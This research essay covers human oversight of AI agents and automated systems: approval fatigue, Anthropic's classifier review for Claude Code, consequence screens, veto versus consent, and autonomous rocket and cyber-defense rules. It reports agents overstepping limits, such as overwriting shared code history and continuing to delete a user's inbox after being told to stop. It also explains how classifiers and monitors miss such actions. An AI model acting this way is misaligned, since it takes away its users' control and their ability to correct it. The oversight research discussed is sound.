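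A person who approves an agent's plan decides whether it should do the job and roughly how. Approving individual commands means deciding whether to go ahead with each step, so a job with 100 commands can require 100 approvals.

The user of a coding agent rarely faces a deadline like a missile crew's. If the user answers late, the agent usually just sits idle, though that can still be annoying, for example when it stops two minutes after the user has gone to lunch. Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, and users can do something else during them only if the agent doesn't keep stopping.

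The person's attention is the scarcer resource. If someone takes 16 seconds to read and answer each request, 100 requests take about 27 minutes. The earlier comparison left out this time, which may be the largest drawback of asking here.

### Do people check what they approve?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve the single actions by reflex.

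We can't conclude from those two percentages alone that people judge plans better than commands. Most commands are harmless, so even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. Someone may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach. And a plan usually arrives while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission request may interrupt something else. To compare people's judgment, we would need to know how many plans and how many commands deserved rejection.

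Anthropic ran an experiment that answers this for commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (The dangerous command never ran.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier, meaning a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals also show how much the two overlapped:

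| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had checked everything the classifier let through, they would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Engineers call this approval fatigue, and it resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, because more than four in five testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests.

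The 13.6% rate may not hold for all users. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't hurt them, and an engineer might read more carefully when a command could delete their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, these problems are unlikely to reverse a difference as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

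Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people who turned on automated review may have been doing different work.

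### Requests that say too little

People approve bad commands partly because it's often unclear from the request what the command will do. In the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, user review was a factor in 105 of 290 cases. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some cases involved both. These are public complaints, so they don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use.

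In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file. The agent asked to run a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. Few people would read all that to approve changing one word. The agent also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place, so a user who accepted would also have approved later edits to other files.

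As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any code run through Python or a similar interpreter, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions only grow, because products have no systematic way to narrow them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and then surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may be tired of answering. Products tend to offer a wider permission in the middle of a task, when the user most wants the requests to stop, and that is a poor time to make a lasting decision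 about what an agent may do.

### Showing the consequence

A better request would include the action's consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoice rows.

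Their alternative screen quotes the user's original instruction and lists the exact file and recipient. It then states the combined effect. In this case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows, so sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still decides whether it is one.

They tested this screen against three others with 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one screen for 12 decisions, making 960 in total. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

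| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same information, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

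Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organizing that information around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced approved violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People using it also refused slightly more legitimate requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the consequence screen than with the log, approving 7 of 30 violations with each.

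The participants had reason to be alert because half of the requests were bad. Violations are rare in real work, and people there might stop reading a consequence screen too. The screen also takes twice as long to read, so it makes more sense for the few actions that deserve half a minute than for a request that appears 100 times a day.

The screen depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations. A user who trusts the screen could easily miss violations like the other 13.

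### Letting software review the actions

Software that can detect a violation can also block it without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small language models as agents. In 120 runs per agent, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped each agent from completing four of the 120 legitimate tasks.

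Claude Code's automated review works similarly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The agent can always read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier for review.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it reviews the action again with more reasoning. It is given the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

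In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, while the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history, which the request didn't cover. The classifier has trouble with decisions about whether to act when, as here, they are hidden inside a task. It can infer what the user meant only from what they wrote, while the user could have answered in a few seconds.

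Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier account, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every request, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do.

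### What happens when the software asks a person anyway?

A reviewer that finds a risky action can block it or pass it to the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied this choice with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 11 necessary actions and seven that went beyond the user's requests, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

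One group approved or refused every action. The second group reviewed only the actions that a model did not let through. The third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Person decides every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
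| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests answered | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because people used them to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

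The model in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions but passed them to the participants, who approved them in 142 of 308 cases. Accurate detection didn't help much because the participants still made the final decision. If the model had blocked those actions and told the assistant to continue without them, none would have happened.

It's debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as an unrequested action, and almost everyone allowed it. People may have decided they wanted some of the extras, especially since no real money was involved. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The difference between that group and the group with model review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

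When these participants had to approve every action, they refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The actions were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, all in plain language, which may have made it easier to pay attention.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop approving each step. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

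Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and overriding it when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves nothing beforehand will also have more mistakes left to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that many experienced users are still involved, but not how many harmful actions they catch in time.

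The agent can also decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. A question about which approach to take may be harder to answer by reflex than a yes-or-no request.

### Choosing when to check

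Some agents ask for no approval along the way and show only the finished result. This saves the user's attention but can waste a lot of work, because an early mistake may spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for deciding where to put checks before the final result.

They first watched eight people use agents. Most would look at the final result and, if it was wrong, search the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point on. The model estimates how long all this takes. If the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j, the expected time to the end is

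time to check at j
+ P(no error) × best time from j
+ Σ P(first error at m) × [time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j + best time from m − 1]

The sum covers each step m between i and j where the first error might be. "Best time" means the shortest expected time with well-placed later checks. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backward. For each earlier point, it compares every possible next check and keeps the fastest. Checks therefore come closer together when steps are unreliable or slow to redo, and further apart when checking is slow.

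One of their test tasks was editing images in 12 steps, each of which took ten seconds and had a 91% chance of success. The chance of getting all 12 right is 32%. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a check after step 6, it has to redo five, which takes 50. But if the mistake is in step 12, the earlier check takes up time without reducing the number of steps to redo.

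In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that edited images, filled shopping carts and played a cooking game. For each kind of task, everyone tried both intermediate checks placed by the model and checking only at the end. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.7 seconds with checking only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

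These results support using a few well-chosen checks over none, but the study didn't compare such checks with approving every step or approving a plan. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so checks were useful more often than they would be with a reliable agent. If each of the 12 steps had a 99% chance of success, the whole task would succeed 89% of the time, and there would be much less reason to stop for a check partway through.

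The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so it would treat an email to the wrong customer like a badly cropped photo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include other kinds of harm and might require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Who chooses the method?

Approving a plan gives a person some say over how an agent acts as well as whether it acts, and many people seem to want that. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on the development of an AI model of the same name, in which nearly all tasks involved AI agents. It draws on 769 task records from 56 participants and separates who proposed each choice from who made it. Humans made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters, even though the most common pattern for methods or parameters was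 for the AI to propose and a human to select.

The sample is narrow because the participants were building an AI model on a single project. They described their own decisions, and people may overstate their role in choosing. An agent that draws up the options can also influence a choice that a human formally makes. But the record is good evidence that skilled users don't automatically let the machine decide how to do the work.

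The same researchers kept the choice of method but often gave up approving individual steps. Many ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long jobs wouldn't stall. In four weeks of logs from 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5.

They also gave much of their direction after the AI had produced its work. The AI's main output needed substantial revision in 56.5% of the 627 tasks with a known outcome, and in most of those cases the AI made the changes after a human gave feedback.

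A person who approves a plan still has to rely on the agent to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which one component writes a plan and another carries it out, but nothing forces the second to follow the plan. The most frequent mistake Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what an agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 but had selected July 9.

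One remedy is to have the user approve the plan and then each step, as participants could in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an assistant for everyday tasks. But this brings back the burden of constant requests. A harness could instead request further approval only when an action falls outside the approved plan.

### Which steps still need their own question?

The evidence best supports making plan approval the person's main decision before work starts. People engage with plans enough to reject many of them, and plans cover the choices of method that users seem to want to make. The evidence is incomplete, because none of these studies tested whether people would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

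If the user can undo the agent's changes, reviewing the finished result can replace most requests for approval during the task. Zhong and colleagues tested this with their file system for provisional changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as with ordinary permission requests, and needed fewer interactions with the user. In 11 other tasks, a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes at the end in the other three.

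An agent still has reason to ask separately before it takes an action the user can't undo, such as making a payment or reading a password. The same applies to steps that affect other people's work or that the original request may not have covered. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues were similarly more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and most reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

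An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions needn't ask often. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified the actions with limited information. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, so the share may be higher in other fields.

A rough calculation shows how much attention this could save. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful and the agent asks about every command. If people stop 13.6% of the harmful ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, they answer about 7,400 requests for each one they stop, which takes 33 hours at 16 seconds per request. Now suppose that software handles the clear cases and asks only about doubtful ones, one in ten of which is harmful. If people stop 76% of the harmful ones, as they did with the consequence screen, they answer about 13 requests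 for each one they stop, which takes about seven minutes at 33 seconds per request.

The shares of harmful commands are invented and the other numbers come from different experiments, so the real gap could be much smaller. The calculation also ignores harmful actions that the software wrongly allows without asking. But it is still a reason for designers to ask users only a few questions that state the consequence, and to leave the rest to software.

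A person who refuses to let an agent delete a backup may object to that one deletion or to freeing space by deleting anything at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people specify whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may try the same idea again with a different command.

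## Can a veto or rules set in advance replace a decision in the moment?

A veto can replace a decision in the moment if somebody is watching, can tell in time that the machine is wrong, and has a way to stop it. In experiments, people often fail to do this, although they also often approve bad proposals when asked for approval. Rules set in advance don't need anyone to be present, so they can handle events too fast for people. They are easiest to justify when software can measure the triggering condition reliably or when people can undo whatever the machine does.

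### What a veto requires

Much of the research on watching a machine and stepping in comes from airline cockpits. Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) describes how pilots fail at each stage. They tend to check only the instruments they expect to change, so they miss anything extra that the automation does. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

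Noticing a problem isn't enough if the person can't work out what is causing it. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on a mode that made the autopilot try to climb. The crew could tell something was wrong but not what, and on that model they couldn't overpower the autopilot by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

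AI agents can also be hard to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A typed instruction works only if the model follows it, so a reliable veto has to be in the harness, which can refuse to run the agent's next command.

Designers can test whether a veto works by timing people as they take over from the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does meanwhile. Someone might acknowledge an alert in ten seconds but need two minutes to understand it. A 30-second veto window would then be too short, even though the log would show a prompt response.

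### When silence means yes

Consent and veto differ most when nobody answers. Under consent the machine then does nothing, and under a veto it acts. Using the quantities from the earlier cost comparison, the expected loss when nobody answers is

consent: pL

veto: pD + (1 − p)F

Here D is the loss from waiting until the time for a veto runs out. A veto is therefore better than consent when

p(L − D) > (1 − p)F

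The chance that the person answers in time affects how much the choice of arrangement matters but not which arrangement is better, so it doesn't appear in this condition. The table uses an assumed 70% chance of an answer in time, with p = 0.5, L = 100, D = 5, and the same accuracy as before when people answer (h = 0.95 and r = 0.9).

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Expected loss under consent | Expected loss under a veto |
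|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.8 | **11.6** |
| 150 | **23.7** | 31.9 |

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues think a veto can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but is dangerous in military command, where the situation is much less certain.

The calculation assumes that people judge equally well under both arrangements. They may not, because a person with a veto can let a bad action through by doing nothing.

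### Experiments with simulated drones

In a 2002 experiment, Heath Ruff and colleagues had people supervise up to four simulated drones and compared requiring their consent before the machine acted with giving them a veto. Consent led to better performance and awareness of the situation. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up found no difference.

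Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. They assigned three people to each of four versions of the software. In the veto version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the person could stop it. In the other three, the person armed and fired the weapons, with help in planning the schedule that increased from one version to the next.

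Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The four groups performed about equally well in the quieter session. In the busier one, the veto group did about as well as the two groups with the least help, and the group whose software predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes did worst. The researchers treat this last version as the closest to consent, but it is a poor test of consent because participants weren't approving shots that the software had proposed.

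Commanders sometimes canceled a target in a chat message, and a participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy it by mistake. This happened seven times in the busier sessions and once in the quieter ones. The veto group made more of these mistakes than two of the other groups, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to too much trust in the software. But the group with the least automation also made more of them, and it had no automatic firing to trust. The differences weren't statistically significant, and groups of three are too small to establish whether too much trust caused the veto group's mistakes.

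A veto also doesn't let one person supervise an unlimited number of machines. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that delays from losing track of the situation reduce the number of drones a person can handle by 36%, even when the software acts unless the person vetoes it.

Consent can fail in a similar way when the machine is usually right. In an experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, people approved or rejected plans for four to eight simulated combat drones. They got used to accepting them, and destroyed more objects that weren't targets at higher levels of automation.

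### Pilots who approved flawed proposals

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, separate two kinds of problem a pilot might need to catch, which roughly match the split between whether to act and how. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when air traffic control tells an aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction may be fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an undesirable way.

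Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots with automation that needed their consent before it acted. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents with instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at detecting implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected.

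Olson's 2001 review reports that some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent when the pilot selects a different runway, on the assumption that the aircraft will approach from a new direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to obey those limits. The pilot approved the change of runway but often doesn't notice that the limits were deleted.

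This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on consent to control how a machine carries out a decision. The pilots were trained and were using a familiar type of aircraft, but they still had trouble predicting what their approval would cause. The software could reduce the problem by displaying everything it will change beyond the request, as a consequence screen does for an AI agent.

Preparing the action automatically can make it harder to stop. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) describes a simulator study in which one system loaded the controller's instructions straight into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about what the aircraft was doing and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed unexpectedly, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.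 It also reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and when they had low trust in the automation. So making people more suspicious of the machine isn't enough to make them better at checking it.

### What an advance authorization contains

An advance authorization, such as the settings of an implanted defibrillator, limits how the machine may act, as an envelope does, but also determines when it may start. The table compares, part by part, an authorization for destroying an off-course rocket with a hypothetical one for disconnecting an infected office computer.

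| Part | Off-course rocket | Infected office computer |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Flight data break a rule set before launch | Software detects known malicious code |
| Permitted means | End the flight | Cut the computer's network connection |
| Limits | Only the rocket that carries the system | At most five computers at once, and no servers |
| Expiry | The system disarms when its mission ends | The connection returns after an hour unless a person extends the cut |
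| Who may change it | Range safety officials | The head of security |

Whoever sets the triggering condition has to choose an acceptable error rate. By the earlier cost comparison, acting is better than not acting when

p > F ÷ (F + L)

If failing to stop a dangerous rocket would do 99 times as much harm as destroying a safe one, a rocket should be destroyed once the chance that it is dangerous reaches 1%. Among rockets right at that threshold, the system would destroy 99 safe ones for every dangerous one. An official who is uncomfortable with that ratio could choose a different threshold, but doing so would imply a different judgment about how much people on the ground are worth compared with rockets.

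Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that armies should decide beforehand how to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. Santoro thinks a stressed operator can't strike this balance consistently, so commanders should build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of engagements, instead of approving each shot.

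The argument is strong when the operator has only the information the software has, but weaker when the operator might know something else, such as that a friendly aircraft is due back. An operator watching for unusual patterns will also see one only after several engagements, and by then the system may have killed people by mistake. A commander would need good evidence about a weapon system's error rate before turning it on.

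### Destroying a rocket automatically

The United States now uses preset rules instead of a human decision to determine when to destroy a rocket that veers off course. The old method needed a room full of people at consoles, one of whom would turn a key to destroy the rocket, as a Space Force officer explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Sending the command took time, which left about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. With so little time, an officer could easily destroy a rocket that posed no danger.

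In the automatic version, computers on the rocket track its position and speed with satellite navigation and motion sensors. They predict where it would come down and check its flight against a set of rules. In *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a presentation on NASA's prototype, Simpson explains that range safety officials determine the rules. The designers based the rule types on those human officers already used. According to Tech Briefs, four types are enough to reproduce a wide variety of the officers' rules, and one of the four ends the flight when certain measurements cross a limit.

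Deciding faster also lets the system wait longer before destroying a rocket. Suppose the predicted landing point is moving toward a town at 2 kilometers per second. An officer who needs 2.5 seconds to decide has to start when that point is at least 5 kilometers from the edge of the protected area, plus an allowance for sending the command. A computer that needs a tenth of a second can wait until the landing point is 200 meters away. In the meantime, some rockets that the officer would have had to destroy could recover or turn away.

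The auto-destruct system flew on several launches in a "shadow" backup mode before it first served as the main destruct system, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in February 2017, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. Mobility Engineering reports that all rockets launching from federal ranges must use such a system from 2025.

Good rules can still produce bad decisions if the data or settings are wrong. NASA's *KSC Technology Development and Application 2006-2007* describes two errors on an early test flight that an official would not have found by reading only the rules. Poor satellite reception disrupted the navigation data, so one of the computers wrongly detected that the first stage had burned out and the second had ignited. A setup mistake also made the system time one of its checks from second-stage ignition instead of from launch.

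An authorization for uncrewed rockets doesn't automatically cover rockets with people on board. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that crewed missions have additional safety requirements and that NASA must certify each flight. A mistaken destruct command could kill the crew, so F is much larger. According to a presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019), the automatic system can also just advise the crew.

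Preset rules suit rockets unusually well. The system has one thing to do, and the rocket's path follows well-understood physics. Officials can adjust the rules before launch, and the authorization lasts only minutes.

### Responding to intruders in a computer network

Cyber defenders are similarly short of time, but they also face an opponent. An intruder who breaks into one computer usually tries to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to reach another computer, and 51 seconds in the fastest case.

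Suppose software detects the intruder after ten minutes. In the average case, a security analyst has 38 minutes left to respond, which is enough if someone is on duty and notices the alert among hundreds of others. In the fastest case, the intruder reaches another computer before the alert appears. Even with instant detection, 51 seconds is hardly enough to read the alert and look into it. Attackers also have much better AI tools than they did in 2024, so analysts may now have even less time. A company that requires a person to approve every response will stop some intruders but not the fastest ones.

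Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes advance authorization for these cases. An accountable person would define a set of actions that the software can take at full speed, and the organization must be able to reverse any of them within a tolerable time. The software would have to ask before doing anything else. If there isn't time to ask, it couldn't take the action at all. Ghanem's framework assigns different amounts of freedom to different actions:

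| Action | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Sort and rank alerts | Act alone |
| Block a source or slow a connection, with automatic expiry | Act within preset limits, while a person can step in |
| Isolate an important computer, if the company has tested restoring it automatically | Act within preset limits, while a person can step in |
| Isolate the same computer without a tested way to restore it | Ask first |
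| Widen the limits or switch off a safeguard | Nothing, because a person always decides |

A tested way to restore the computer matters because even a good detector will isolate healthy computers. If it checks 50,000 harmless events a year and misjudges 0.1% of them, it will isolate 50 computers by mistake. If each is an office laptop that comes back after 20 minutes, the company loses about 17 hours of laptop time. If one of the 50 runs a hospital's drug records and staff can't restart it, that false alarm could do more harm than an intruder.

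Ghanem proposes a conceptual framework and reports no experiment. He predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample of the automatic ones afterward will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. His prediction fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but nobody has tested it for this kind of defense.

Ghanem's emphasis on reversible actions would also rule out destroying a rocket, which can't be undone. His more formal rule fits rockets better because it allows automatic action, even if irreversible, when time is short and an independent check can confirm that the action is right. A system can sometimes manage with either reversible actions, which make mistakes less harmful, or a reliable trigger, which makes them rarer.

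### Cases that the rules don't cover

People who set rules in advance can't anticipate every case. In Yan's experiment with standing rules, five of the assistant's 18 actions fit none of the four categories, so they ran automatically without any decision from the user. Yan also built software that applies such rules to real tools and asks the user when no rule applies, which is safer if there is time to ask.

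The software also has to identify which rule applies. Yan tested it on 100 unfamiliar tools, many deliberately ambiguous or risky. It identified the same main action as human reviewers for 90% of the tools, but the same full list of actions for only 69%. A ban on deletion gives a user little protection if the software fails to identify that a tool can delete things.

Santoro replies that a situation too unusual for the software will probably also defeat a person who has seconds to decide. He is often right, but whoever writes the rules can choose a mild default, such as slowing a suspicious connection without cutting it off, for situations the software doesn't recognize.

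### Opponents who learn the triggers

Intruders, unlike rockets, try to fool the safety systems that watch them. Ghanem points out that defenses built from the same AI models behave predictably, so an attack that gets past one of them may get past many others. An intruder who knows the threshold that triggers a defense can stay just below it or set it off on purpose. If ten failed logins make the software isolate a server, an attacker can take the server offline by typing the wrong password ten times.

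The best protection against the second trick is to limit how much the machine can do before a person gets involved. If it may isolate only five computers at once, an attacker can't use it to shut down the whole company. But the limit also helps real intruders, because once they have used up the five isolations, the software can't isolate a sixth computer without a person's approval.

Automatic expiry has a similar weakness. A block that ends after an hour does less harm to a customer whom the software locked out by mistake, but a patient intruder can wait an hour and try again. It works better if the software imposes the block immediately and a person reviews it within the hour and decides whether to extend it.

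### Limits that widen over time

People who get tired of interruptions tend to ask for wider limits, and each extension can look small. Ghanem would treat each extension as a new decision and record who made it. An expiry date on the authorization would help, because someone would have to renew it. Otherwise, a mode that a commander turns on for one dangerous night could still be on months later. This is also a risk with Golden Dome, where officials plan to automate more as a threat grows.

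Switching modes can confuse the people supervising the machine. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which people assigned tasks to simulated drones and then planned new routes for them. They did worse when one job was highly automated and the other wasn't than when both had a similar level of automation, apparently because they lost track of what the software would do by itself. An authorization with a few clear modes is therefore safer than one with a separate setting for every task.

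### People who never see an individual case

The person who signs an advance authorization may never see any of the cases it covers, but they can still be responsible for the rule, the evidence behind it and the decision to keep using it. Santoro would extend responsibility to the people who design, buy and deploy the system, and would distinguish honest mistakes from negligence, as armies already do with soldiers. That seems fair, but if so many people share responsibility, none of them may have a strong reason to check the results. Ghanem avoids this by naming one owner who answers for what the system does.

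The owner needs to review a large enough sample of automatic actions. If 1% of them are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 has only about a 39% chance of finding a mistake. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%, assuming the reviewer recognizes a mistake when they see it. For rare but terrible errors, no practical sample is large enough, so the owner has to rely more on rehearsal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests planting flawed proposals to see whether reviewers notice, with a safeguard that blocks them before they take effect. A security team could similarly test automatic responses with staged attacks and drills in stopping the system.

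### Buying time with a holding action

A holding action, such as slowing a suspicious connection, limits the damage while a person makes the main decision. Earlier detection also gives the person more time, but early warnings are usually based on weaker evidence, so there are more false alarms.

In the earlier comparison, when F and the delay loss were both 40, acting at once had an expected loss of 20 and was better than asking first. A holding action that reduces the delay loss to 5 lowers the expected loss from asking to 6.9, plus any loss from the holding action itself. Holding and then asking is therefore the best choice as long as the holding action adds a loss of less than about 13.

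The machine should usually take the holding action by itself, because asking for more time can give a busy person more work. Cummings and Mitchell let participants request delays to their drones' attacks. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline had no chance. Overloaded participants made more requests and had trouble judging when to make them, which added to their workload and hurt their performance.

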